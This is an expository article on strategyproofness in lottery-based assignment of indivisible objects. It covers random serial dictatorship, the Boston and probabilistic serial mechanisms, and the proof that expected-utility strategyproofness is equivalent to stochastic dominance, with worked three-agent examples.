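# Strategyproofness in random assignment mechanisms

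## Assigning objects to people by lottery

A random assignment mechanism is a rule for allocating indivisible objects by lottery, without payments. People report how they rank the objects, the rule turns those reports into probabilities, and a draw determines who gets what. Economists and social choice theorists (who study how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions) have worked on such rules since the 1970s. Much of that work concerns strategyproofness, which means roughly that no one can improve their prospects by reporting a false ranking.

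Lotteries of this kind are common. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) mentions seats at popular public schools, dormitory rooms, university courses, offices, parking spaces and jury duty. The United States gave away land in Oklahoma by lottery in 1901 and radio frequencies from 1981 to 1993. In each case, the thing is hard to divide and something rules out selling it to the highest bidder. The obstacle may be moral, as with human organs, or a worry that a price would send the best school seats to the richest families.

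The organiser also doesn't know what each applicant wants. A housing office can ask, but it can't check the answers. If lying sometimes helps an applicant, some will lie, and the office will then assign rooms using false preferences.

A lottery can treat people with the same preferences equally without wasting objects. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with a large room and a small one, and both want the large one. A deterministic rule returns a single definite allocation for each set of reports. If it gives Ana the large room, Ben gets the small one, although he reported the same ranking. Such a rule can treat them alike only by giving the large room to neither of them. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) make the general point in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that when everybody has the same favourite and there is no money to even things out, a fair deterministic rule has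 to waste that favourite.

A fair coin toss is better because it gives Ana and Ben each a one-half chance of the large room and leaves no room empty. Economists say that a rule satisfies equal treatment of equals when agents who report the same ranking get the same chances. Ana and Ben are equal only before the toss (*ex ante*). Afterwards (*ex post*), one of them has the large room and the other would like to swap. Organisers often use a waiting list instead, which gives a reason for putting Ana first, but the assignment then depends on something other than the two rankings.

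### Matchings and tables of chances

The people are *agents* and the things are *objects*. Each agent has a *ranking*, an order of the objects from best to worst without ties, written a > b > c. A *profile* is a list of rankings, one for each agent. A *matching* is a definite allocation in which each agent gets at most one object and each object goes to at most one agent. If n agents each get one of n objects, there are n! possible matchings, which is 6 for three agents and more than 3.6 million for ten.

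A *random assignment* is a lottery over matchings. A full description requires a probability for every matching, so economists usually summarise it in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each object. Each entry is the probability that the agent receives the object. Each row sums to one because each agent gets exactly one object, and each column sums to one because each object goes to exactly one agent. When there are not enough objects for everyone, Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, add a dummy object that represents getting nothing and has room for every agent.

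Different lotteries over matchings can produce the same table of each agent's chances of getting each object. Suppose three agents each have a one-third chance of getting each of the objects a, b and c. Let bca denote the matching that gives b to agent 1, c to agent 2 and a to agent 3. A lottery that picks abc, bca or cab with equal probability produces this table, and so does one that picks acb, bac or cba with equal probability. The two lotteries have no matching in common.

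This loss is harmless for incentives under the usual assumption that agents care only about the object they receive, since an agent's own row then contains everything that matters to them. It can matter for efficiency. A matching is Pareto efficient if no other matching makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Basteck and Ehlers cite an observation by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez that a lottery over efficient matchings can have the same table as a lottery over inefficient ones.

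A *mechanism* is a rule that takes the agents' reports and returns a random assignment. An *ordinal* mechanism takes rankings, and a *cardinal* one takes numerical utilities.

### From a table back to a lottery

A lottery's table of chances can be calculated by addition. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem gives the less obvious converse for square tables. If the entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to one, some lottery over matchings produces exactly those chances.

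Chen and de Raaij (2026), in *Random Assignment*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, work with this table:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The method is to peel off one matching at a time. Start with any matching that uses only positive entries, say 1–a, 2–b, 3–c. Its entries are 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, and the smallest is 1/2, so this matching gets probability 1/2. Subtract 1/2 from each of the three entries:

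| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The next matching is 1–b, 2–a, 3–c, whose smallest entry is 1/6. Subtracting 1/6 from each of its entries leaves only 1/3 on each entry of the matching 1–c, 2–a, 3–b. The lottery therefore chooses among three matchings, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Each subtraction turns at least one more entry into zero, so a table for n agents needs at most n² steps.

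Until the matrix is reduced to zero, there is always another matching to subtract. After each subtraction, all the rows and columns still have the same sum, s. The rows of any k agents therefore total k·s. Since no column totals more than s, the positive entries in those rows must cover at least k objects. Hall's marriage theorem then guarantees a matching that uses only positive entries.

This theorem lets a designer choose the chances first and then design the draw, but it depends on each agent receiving one object. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) gives the example of college students who need dormitory rooms over four years, where there may be no workable lottery that produces a given table of chances. Budish and colleagues determined how far the theorem extends, and it covers schools with many seats and certain quotas on who fills them.

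### Random serial dictatorship

The best-known ordinal mechanism is *random serial dictatorship* (RSD), also called random priority. It puts the agents in an order drawn uniformly at random, and each agent in turn takes their favourite among the remaining objects. This doesn't require computing the table of chances, which is the average of the assignments over all n! orders.

Mennle and Seuken use a profile with three agents that is small enough to work through by hand:

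- Agent 1: a > b > c
- Agent 2: b > a > c
- Agent 3: b > c > a

Agents 2 and 3 compete for b, while agent 1 has a different favourite. RSD gives the following results, one row for each order.

| Order of choosing | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | a | b | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | a | b | c |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

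Each order has probability 1/6, so counting down the columns gives the chances:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Agent 1 loses a only in the last order, when agent 3 takes b and agent 2 takes a instead. By then b is gone too, so agent 1 never gets their second choice. RSD treats equals equally because two agents with the same ranking are equally likely to hold any given place in the order.

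### Utilities and dominant strategies

A ranking of objects often isn't enough to compare lotteries over them. The RSD row above gives agent 1 a 5/6 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of c. Whether agent 1 would prefer that lottery to getting b for certain depends on how much better a is than b, which the ranking a > b > c doesn't show.

Economists compare lotteries using a *consistent utility function*, which gives each object a number, with higher numbers for objects the agent ranks higher. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum, over all objects, of the chance of getting the object times its number. Suppose agent 1's numbers for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0. The RSD row has expected utility 5/6 × 10, about 8.3, and getting b for certain has expected utility 9, so agent 1 prefers b. If the numbers are 10, 2 and 0 instead, the row still has expected utility of about 8.3 but b has only 2,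 so agent 1 prefers the row. Both sets of numbers are consistent with the ranking a, b, c.

In game theory, a *weakly dominant strategy* is a way of reporting that gives an agent at least as much expected utility as any other report, whatever the other agents report. "Weakly" means that another report may do equally well.

Many mechanisms offer no such strategy. Under the Boston mechanism, each object goes to someone who ranked it first, with a draw if several did, and the losers then apply for their second choices among whatever is left. Suppose agent 2 ranks b > a > c, with utilities of 10, 9 and 0. If the other two agents both rank c first, agent 2 is certain to get b by reporting honestly. If they also report b > a > c, an honest report gives agent 2 a one-third chance of each object, worth about 6.3, while falsely ranking a first guarantees a, worth 9. The best report depends on what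 the others do, so agent 2 has to guess. Schools in Minneapolis, Seattle and other places have used variants of this mechanism, according to Mennle and Seuken.

Under RSD, the same lie against the same two opponents gives agent 2 a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of c, for an expected utility of 6, compared with 6.3 from reporting truthfully. A mechanism is strategyproof if truthful reporting is weakly dominant for every agent and every utility function consistent with that agent's preferences. Its practical appeal is that agents don't need to predict what others will report.

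### Where the subject came from

*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) traces the mathematics of matching n agents with n objects to Birkhoff in 1946 and von Neumann in 1953. The question of whether people report their preferences honestly under lotteries came later, from the study of voting. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studied elections in which the voters' rankings determine the probability of each alternative. It already defined manipulation using expected utility on any scale that "fits" the voter's ranking.

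The simplest strategyproof scheme in Gibbard's paper draws one ballot at random and adopts its top choice. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unattractive, because either a single voter has all the influence or only two fixed alternatives can win.

Gibbard's theorem does not carry over to assignment problems, even though they can be treated as elections in which the alternatives are matchings. The theorem assumes that voters are never indifferent, but an agent who gets a, and cares only about that, is indifferent to who gets b and who gets c. Such ties are common with three or more agents. Gibbard recognized that the theorem fails when ties are allowed, and his counterexample is a serial dictatorship: a dictator narrows the options to their favourites, and a "prime henchman" chooses among those. Strategyproof assignment rules can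 therefore take every agent's ranking into account.

Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a cardinal mechanism for the assignment problem in 1979. As Becker and colleagues describe it, agents receive equal budgets of artificial money and buy probability shares of the objects at prices that make demand equal supply. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, a lottery over assignments can then give each agent the probabilities they bought.

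Reporting utilities is demanding, though, and most real mechanisms collect only rankings. In *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) shifted the theory to rankings. They introduced a stronger standard of efficiency based only on rankings, and the probabilistic serial mechanism, an alternative to RSD that meets it. They also proved that no mechanism for four or more agents can satisfy this standard, strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals together.

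## The expected-utility definition of strategyproofness

Take an agent i whose true ranking is R, and let Q stand for the rankings that all the other agents report. Write pᵢ(j; R, Q) for the chance that agent i gets object j when i reports R and the others report Q. The mechanism is strategyproof if

Σ u(j) · pᵢ(j; R, Q) ≥ Σ u(j) · pᵢ(j; R′, Q)

for every agent i (whatever their true ranking R), every set of reports Q by the others, every false ranking R′, and every utility function u consistent with R. Both sums run over all the objects. The left side is the agent's expected utility from telling the truth and the right side is their expected utility from lying, so no lie ever pays. Mennle and Seuken state the condition in this form and call it expected-utility strategyproofness.

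Gibbard reached the same condition in 1977 by first defining manipulation. A voting scheme is manipulable if there is a voter, a set of ballots, a utility scale that fits the voter's true ranking, and a false ranking that together give the voter a higher expected utility than an honest ballot would. One such combination is enough, even if it never occurs in practice. A scheme is strategyproof if no such combination exists, so an honest ballot must do at least as well for every voter, every set of ballots, every fitting utility scale and every false ranking, as in the definition above.

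Gibbard's work came to involve chance because votes can end in ties. He had argued that it makes no sense to ask whether people can manipulate a voting system without knowing how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by lot, its output is a lottery.

### The three-agent example under RSD

Take again the profile in which agent 1 ranks a > b > c, agent 2 ranks b > a > c and agent 3 ranks b > c > a. An honest agent 1 never gets b under RSD. If b is nearly as good as a, agent 1 might be tempted to report b > a > c, hoping to turn some of the bad outcomes into b. Here is what agent 1 gets in each of the six equally likely orders:

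| Order of choosing | Agent 1 reports a > b > c | Agent 1 reports b > a > c |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | a | a |
| 2, 3, 1 | a | a |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | a |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | c |

The lie changes the result only when agent 1 chooses first, in which case agent 1 takes b while a is still available. Agent 1's chances of getting (a, b, c) go from (5/6, 0, 1/6) to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), so the lie doesn't even reduce the chance of getting c.

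With utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, agent 1's expected utility is 5/6, or about 0.83, from telling the truth and 1/2 + 0.9/3 = 0.80 from lying. For any utilities, the terms for c cancel in the difference between the two sums, so the loss from lying is one third of u(a) − u(b). This loss is positive for every utility function consistent with a > b > c, though it can be tiny if agent 1 is nearly indifferent between a and b.

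Agent 1 has four other false rankings to choose from. Working through the six orders for each one gives the full list of rows that agent 1 can obtain against these two rivals:

| Agent 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Expected utility with (1, 0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c (true) | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| a > c > b | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| b > a > c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.80 |
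| b > c > a | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.47 |
| c > a > b | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.17 |
| c > b > a | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.17 |

To cover all utility functions at once, we can set u(a) = 1, u(c) = 0 and u(b) = t, with t between 0 and 1. This is enough because each row of chances sums to one, so adding a constant to all the utilities adds the same constant to both sides of the inequality, and multiplying them by a positive number scales both sides equally. The expected utilities of the rows are then 5/6, 1/2 + t/3, 1/6 + t/3 and 1/6. The first is the largest for every t below 1.

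This covers only one agent facing one pair of rivals. Truthful reporting is also optimal under RSD in every other case, because an agent's report affects neither their place in the order nor what the people ahead of them take.

Agent 1 loses nothing here by reporting the false ranking a > c > b. Because such ties can occur, honesty need only be weakly dominant. In the extreme case, a mechanism ignores the reports and gives every agent an equal chance of every object, so all reports, including the honest one, are equally good. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, point out that a rule of this kind is truthful simply because the outcome doesn't depend on the reports. A strategyproof mechanism can therefore leave agents with no reason to be honest, even though they can't gain by lying.

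Under RSD the tie depends on the other agents' reports. If agent 2 had ranked a first, and the draw had put agent 2 first, agent 1 second and agent 3 last, agent 1 would have been left with a choice between b and c, and would have received c by reporting the false ranking. So an agent who doesn't know the other reports has a reason to put b above c.

### Why the agent's own row is enough

A mechanism's output is a lottery over whole matchings, but the definition uses only agent i's row of the table. Agent i's expected utility over matchings is the sum, over all matchings, of each matching's probability times the utility of the object it gives agent i. Matchings that give agent i the same object j all have the same utility u(j), and their probabilities add up to the chance that i gets j. Grouping these matchings together therefore gives the sum over objects in the definition.

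The grouping relies on the usual assumption that agents care only about their own object. Chakrabarty and Swamy (2013), in *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, build this assumption into the preferences. It fails for a student who cares who gets the room next door. Two lotteries with the same row could be very different for that student, who might then gain by lying even under a mechanism that counts as strategyproof by this definition.

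Where the assumption holds, a designer can replace one lottery over matchings with another that has the same table without changing anyone's incentives. Babaioff and colleagues use this in a related problem, where each agent can receive several goods and values a bundle at the sum of its parts' values. They start with a mechanism in which agents take turns picking one good each, and the last agent keeps everything left over. Picking honestly is a dominant strategy, and averaging over n starting points gives each agent an expected value of at least 1/n of their total value for the goods.

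The individual outcomes are lopsided, though, because one agent receives all the leftover goods. So Babaioff and colleagues change the lottery but keep each agent's chance of receiving each good, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Every outcome of the new lottery gives each agent at least a fraction 1/(ln n + 3) of their maximin share, which is the value they could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one.

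### What each "every" adds

The definition must cover every agent because a mechanism can remove the incentive to lie for one agent but not for the others. For example, four people could divide four rooms by letting one person pick first and running the Boston mechanism for the other three. The first person gains nothing by lying, but the other three may, depending on what they expect their rivals to report.

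The condition also considers only one agent's misreport at a time, so it doesn't rule out collusion. In the three-agent profile, suppose agent 2 reports b > c > a instead of the truth. Agent 1 now gets a for certain, while agent 2's probability of getting a falls by 1/6 and their probability of getting c rises by 1/6. This makes agent 2 worse off, so it isn't a manipulation in Gibbard's sense. But if agent 1 cares much more about the difference between a and c than agent 2 does, a secret payment could leave both of them better off. Group manipulation is hard to prevent even without payments. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, cite a result by Bade that no mechanism can be immune to manipulation by groups and also satisfy ex-post efficiency (every matching that the lottery can produce is Pareto efficient)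 and equal treatment of equals.

Without the phrase "every set of reports by the others", a mechanism could pass if honesty were best only against the reports that the designer expects. The Boston mechanism, for example, would pass if the designer expected every agent to have a different favourite. Q contains reports, not true preferences, so honesty must be best even if the others are lying, confused or filling in the form at random.

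A weaker condition requires truthful reporting to maximize an agent's expected utility only on average over the agent's beliefs about the others' reports. Dasgupta and Mishra (2020), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, note that a mechanism that meets this condition for all possible beliefs is strategyproof, since an agent could be certain of any particular reports by the others.

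"Every false ranking" matters because a mechanism can be immune to some lies and vulnerable to others. In the Boston mechanism with three agents and three objects, for example, an agent cannot gain from a lie that leaves their first choice in place. If the agent fails to get their first choice and one of the rivals ranked another object first, only one object remains, so the order of the lower choices is irrelevant. If both rivals ranked the agent's first choice first, two objects remain, and applying for the worse one can only hurt. The mechanism would therefore pass a test restricted to such lies, even though ranking a false first choice can raise an agent's expected utility from 6.3 to 9, as in the earlier example.

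The definition covers only the rankings an agent could submit, not other manipulations such as entering the draw twice under two names or swapping assignments afterwards.

The *probabilistic serial* mechanism (PS) fails the expected-utility definition of strategyproofness. PS treats each object as a cake of size one. All agents eat at the same speed, each from their favourite among the cakes that remain, and the share of each cake that an agent has eaten becomes their chance of getting that object. Mennle and Seuken compute what agent 1 gets in the three-agent profile. Honesty yields chances of (3/4, 0, 1/4) for a, b and c, and reporting b > a > c yields (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The same lie yields the same chances under RSD, but honesty gives agent 1 a 5/6 chance of a under RSD and only 3/4 under PS.

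That is enough to make the lie worthwhile for some people. If agent 1's utilities for a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0, honesty gives an expected utility of 0.75 and lying gives 0.80. If they are 1, 0.2 and 0, honesty still gives 0.75, but lying gives only about 0.57. When u(c) = 0, honesty is at least as good as the lie exactly when u(b) is at most three quarters of u(a). Both kinds of agent rank a > b > c, and PS collects only rankings, so neither the mechanism nor the people running it can distinguish them.

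In voting by lottery, it also matters whether the scheme can be chosen after the utility functions are fixed. For any given profile of utility functions, *An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice* (2014) constructs an efficient scheme that is strategyproof for voters with those utilities. But no single efficient scheme that treats all voters alike is strategyproof for all utility functions.

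Requiring this for every utility function also makes the definition awkward to check. With three agents and three objects, there are 3,240 comparisons (3 agents × 6 true rankings × 36 pairs of reports by the others × 5 lies). A computer can run through those quickly, but each comparison has to hold for infinitely many utility functions.

### Mechanisms that ask for utilities

*Ordinality in Random Allocation* (Heo and Manjunath, 2025) defines a mechanism that collects utilities as strategyproof if submitting one's true utility function is a weakly dominant strategy. An agent who reports utilities can lie without changing their ranking, for example by exaggerating how much they want their first choice.

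Some cardinal mechanisms use the sizes of the reported utilities, not just their order, and are still strategyproof. Suppose agent 1 chooses between b for certain and a fair coin toss between a and c, and the other agents receive the remaining objects regardless of their reports. Agent 1 takes b if their utilities for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0, and takes the toss if they are 10, 2 and 0. Either way agent 1 gets the option they prefer, so they have no reason to misreport. An ordinal mechanism would have to give agent 1 the same probabilities in both cases, because the ranking is the same.

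Restricting attention to rankings spares people the burden of reporting utilities, and some people may not have preferences that utilities can represent. Dasgupta and Mishra call the restriction "arguably arbitrary" and note that more mechanisms become available without it. Heo and Manjunath partly defend it by proving that, with three agents, a strategyproof rule must depend only on rankings if it is also efficient in terms of expected utility, no agent can change the others' lotteries without changing their own, and small changes in an agent's stated utilities never make the outcome jump. Whether this holds for more than three agents is an open question.

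### An average over the draw

An agent facing a random assignment mechanism does not know what the others will report or how the draw will turn out. Expected utility is an average over the draw alone, and nobody has to estimate the draw's probabilities because the mechanism fixes them once the reports are in. The inequality must hold separately for each possible set of the other agents' reports.

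Computer scientists use the term "truthful in expectation", which Anshelevich and Sekar (2016), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World*, apply to a randomised mechanism if honest ranking always maximises an agent's expected utility over the mechanism's outcomes. For ordinal mechanisms, this is the same property as expected-utility strategyproofness. Chakrabarty and Swamy call it strong truthfulness. The label "SD-strategyproof" (for stochastic dominance, a way of comparing lotteries) has two meanings. Mennle and Seuken use it for the full property, but *An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice* uses it for a weaker property that PS satisfies, and calls the full property "strongly SD-strategyproof".

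Strategyproofness covers all agents who maximise expected utility, whether they are cautious or risk-seeking. When each agent receives one object, the utility numbers already reflect the agent's attitude to risk. For example, someone who prefers a to b and b to c, but would gladly settle for b to avoid ending up with c, has a u(b) close to u(a). Babaioff and colleagues describe truthfulness in expectation as truthfulness for risk-neutral agents, but in their setting "risk-neutral" means that agents maximise the expected value of the goods they receive.

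Strategyproofness in expected utility does not guarantee that an agent will never regret reporting honestly, although RSD does. When the order is 3, 2, 1, agent 1 gets c and may well be disappointed, but a and b were already taken, so no other report would have helped.

Now suppose that the organisers keep RSD's table of chances for every profile but run the draw differently. They look at the reports, work out the chances, and roll a die. For the two profiles in the example, they use this rule:

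| Roll | Agent 1 reports a > b > c | Agent 1 reports b > a > c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a |
| 2 | a | a |
| 3 | a | a |
| 4 | a | b |
| 5 | a | b |
| 6 | a | c |

Agent 1's chances are the same as before: 5/6 for a and 1/6 for c after an honest report, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 after the lie. The other two agents can also keep their RSD chances, with a suitable matching for each roll. The definition depends only on these chances, so the new mechanism is strategyproof too. But if agent 1 reports honestly and sees the die land on 1, they get c and can work out that lying would have brought them a, which gives them every reason to regret the report.

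Before the roll, honesty is still the best choice. The lie gains u(a) − u(c) on a 1 and loses the same amount on a 6. It also loses u(a) − u(b) on a 4 or a 5, so its expected loss is one third of u(a) − u(b), as under RSD. A stronger property, called universal truthfulness, requires honesty to be best even for an agent who knows the result of the draw in advance. RSD has this property when the organisers draw an order of agents, but the die procedure lacks it even though it gives every agent the same chances.

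## Why the definition is the same as stochastic dominance

Economists usually avoid checking every utility function by working with an equivalent condition that uses only the agent's ranking.

For an agent who ranks a > b > c, one lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of getting a and at least as high a chance of getting either a or b. With m objects, the dominating lottery must give at least as high a chance of getting one of the agent's top k objects, for each k from 1 to m − 1. The case k = m is automatic, since both chances are one.

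A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when the lottery from an honest report stochastically dominates the lottery from every lie. In the earlier notation,

Σ pᵢ(j; R, Q) ≥ Σ pᵢ(j; R′, Q), with both sums over the top k objects of R,

for every agent i, true ranking R, set of reports Q by the others, false ranking R′ and k. The top k objects are those of the true ranking on both sides. Someone who falsely puts b first still wants a.

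### The proof

Number the objects in the agent's true order, so that object 1 is the favourite and object m the worst, and write uₖ for the utility of object k. The utilities form a staircase. Even the worst object is worth uₘ. Getting object m − 1 instead adds the gap uₘ₋₁ − uₘ, getting object m − 2 adds the next gap as well, and so on up to the favourite. The agent therefore collects the gap uₖ − uₖ₊₁ exactly when they receive one of their top k objects. If Fₖ is the chance of that, then

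expected utility = uₘ + Σ Fₖ · (uₖ − uₖ₊₁),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to m − 1. For example, RSD gave agent 1 the row (5/6, 0, 1/6), so F₁ and F₂ are both 5/6. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0 the gaps are 1 and 9, and the formula gives 5/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 9, or about 8.3, as before.

Now compare an honest report with some particular lie. Let Dₖ be Fₖ after the honest report minus Fₖ after the lie, which is honesty's lead in the chance of a top-k object. The term uₘ cancels, leaving

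expected utility of truth − expected utility of the lie = Σ Dₖ · (uₖ − uₖ₊₁).

Every gap is positive because the ranking has no ties and the utilities are consistent with it. So if no Dₖ is negative, the sum can't be negative. Lying therefore can't raise the agent's expected utility for any utilities consistent with the ranking, which proves one direction of the equivalence.

Conversely, suppose that one lead is negative, say Dₖ = −δ. Consider an agent with a utility gap of 1 between objects k and k + 1 and a tiny gap ε between every other pair of neighbours. This agent cares almost entirely about getting one of its top k objects, which the lie makes more likely. The other m − 2 leads are each at most 1, so the agent's expected utility from the truth minus that from the lie is at most −δ + (m − 2)ε. This is negative when ε is small enough, so the agent gains by lying and the mechanism is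 not strategyproof.

Gibbard used almost the same agent in 1977. Suppose a lie raises the chance of getting some top group of alternatives from q to q + ε. Gibbard's agent has a utility between 1 and 1 + ε for everything in the group, and between 0 and ε for everything else. The expected utility is then less than q + ε from honesty and at least q + ε from the lie.

### The proof in numbers

In the running profile, an honest agent 1 has F₁ = F₂ = 5/6 under RSD. Subtracting the corresponding chances after each lie gives honesty's leads:

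| Agent 1's false ranking | D₁ | D₂ | Loss from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > c > b | 0 | 0 | none |
| b > a > c | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 of the gap between a and b |
| b > c > a | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 of the first gap plus 1/3 of the second |
| c > a > b | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 of both gaps |
| c > b > a | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 of both gaps |

No lead is negative, so no agent with this ranking gains from any of the five lies.

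PS fails the same test. In this profile, it gave agent 1 the row (3/4, 0, 1/4) for an honest report and (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) for the lie b > a > c. Reporting honestly raises the agent's chance of a by 1/4 but lowers its chance of a or b from 5/6 to 3/4, so D₂ is −1/12. The agent with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, who gains by lying under PS, is the kind that the proof constructs, since most of the difference in its utilities is between b and c.

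The test also turns an infinite check into a finite one. With three agents and three objects, each of the 3,240 comparisons requires checking two inequalities between probabilities, and a computer can check all 6,480.

### Attitudes to risk

A mechanism that passes the test needs no information about agents' utilities, or the attitudes to risk that they reflect. Suppose agent 1 can have either b for certain or a lottery that gives a with probability t and c otherwise. If u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0, agent 1 is indifferent between the two when t = u(b), so a more cautious agent has a higher u(b).

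Under RSD, the lie b > a > c lowers agent 1's expected utility by (1 − t)/3. This loss shrinks as agent 1 becomes more cautious, but it never becomes a gain. Under PS, the same lie raises agent 1's expected utility when t is above 3/4, so the best report depends on how cautious agent 1 is.

Making an agent more or less cautious changes the sizes of the gaps between utilities but not their signs, because the ranking stays the same. Honesty therefore remains optimal if no lead is negative. Carroll (2018) observes in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences* that this holds even for people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they never prefer a lottery to one that dominates it.

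### Lotteries that can't be compared

Stochastic dominance leaves some pairs of lotteries unordered, which is why Ben Zaquen and Holzman call it a partial order. Agent 1's two rows under PS are such a pair. Neither row dominates the other, because reporting honestly gives a better chance of a while lying gives a better chance of avoiding c. People who rank a > b > c can reasonably prefer either one.

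Strategyproofness therefore requires the honest lottery to dominate every lottery that the agent could get by lying, so it has to be comparable with all of them. PS meets a weaker requirement, that no lie leads to a lottery that dominates the honest one. The two requirements coincide for deterministic mechanisms, because each report then leads to a single object for certain, and an agent can rank any two objects.

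### Where the condition comes from

In an ordinal mechanism, agents rank objects but receive lotteries, and stochastic dominance uses these rankings to compare the lotteries. According to Cho's *Probabilistic Assignment* (2013), Bogomolnaia and Moulin were the first to use it this way in assignment problems, though Gibbard had "in effect" used it much earlier for voting. Gibbard's definition is about expected utility, but the lemma with near-two-valued utilities turns it into a condition on the probability of each top group.

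Mennle and Seuken state both definitions and credit their equivalence to Erdil's *Strategy-proof stochastic assignment* (2014), which also uses stochastic dominance to compare mechanisms with one another. Papers now commonly use the dominance form as the official definition. Basteck's *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) does so and puts the expected-utility version in a footnote. Basteck and Ehlers also adopted the dominance form in August 2026, with the expected-utility version stated beside it.

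### Does it ask too much?

The proof also shows that a mechanism fails to be strategyproof if even one agent with an extreme utility function could gain by misreporting, even if nobody like that has ever applied for a room. A designer often knows something about how strongly people feel. For example, a housing office might be sure that everyone who wants a single room much prefers it to sharing, and might see no reason to guard against hypothetical applicants who barely care.

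Lederer (2025) addresses this objection for voting by lottery in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*. Lederer fixes a set of utility functions and requires honesty to be optimal only for voters whose utilities belong to it. One scheme in the paper modifies Gibbard's random ballot. If at least n − k of the n voters share a favourite, that alternative wins with certainty, and otherwise the scheme uses the random ballot.

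The formula for the leads shows which voters would lie. Suppose a voter's second choice is one vote short of winning outright, and k other voters all back this voter's last choice. An honest ballot gives the voter's favourite a chance of 1/n and the last choice a chance of k/n. If the voter switches to the second choice, that choice wins for certain. So D₁ is 1/n, and every later lead is −k/n. Honesty is optimal exactly when the gap between the first and second choices is at least k times the gap between the second and the last. Lederer proves that voters who meet this condition never gain by lying in any other situation.

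Knowing how intense voters' preferences are lets the designer use a scheme that leaves less to chance, which Gibbard's theorem would otherwise forbid for schemes that treat voters equally. But the required intensity rises quickly with the number of dissenters the scheme ignores. For the scheme to ignore ten dissenters, voters must care ten times as much about getting their first choice rather than their second as about getting their second rather than their last.

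A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. Lederer shows that with four or more alternatives, no scheme can both make honest voting optimal and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. This holds even if all voters attach the same numbers to their first, second, third and later choices, and the designer knows those numbers.

Lederer also finds that the gains vanish if some voters are nearly indifferent between their top two alternatives. An efficient scheme that is strategyproof for those voters can give an alternative with ℓ first-place votes hardly more than its random-ballot chance of ℓ/n. Near-indifference is often normal in assignment, since two rooms on the same corridor may differ only in the view. Someone who is nearly indifferent between them and dreads the third room gives up almost nothing by reversing them, and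 may gain a lot if that improves the chance of avoiding the third. The PS example has this form.

For a given ranking, honesty's advantage over a lie is a weighted sum of the gaps, so if honesty is optimal for two utility functions consistent with that ranking, it is also optimal for every average of them. Cho proves the much stronger result that a mechanism is fully strategyproof if two extreme kinds of agent can never gain by lying. Agents of the first kind care most about their chance of getting their favourite, and consider their second choice only to break ties, then their third, and so on. Agents of the second kind care most about avoiding their last choice, then their second-to-last, and so on.

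With three objects this is immediate, because the first kind guarantees that D₁ is not negative, the second does the same for D₂, and there are no other leads. With four objects the result is surprising. Suppose honesty gives the chances (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and a lie gives (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4). Both extreme kinds prefer honesty, which gives a better chance of the favourite and no chance of the worst object. But D₂ is −1/4, so someone who mainly wants one of the top two objects would lie. Cho's theorem implies that a mechanism with these two lotteries must give one of the extreme kinds a reason to lie somewhere else, perhaps with a different true ranking. A designer who can't exclude either extreme therefore gains nothing by weakening the definition.

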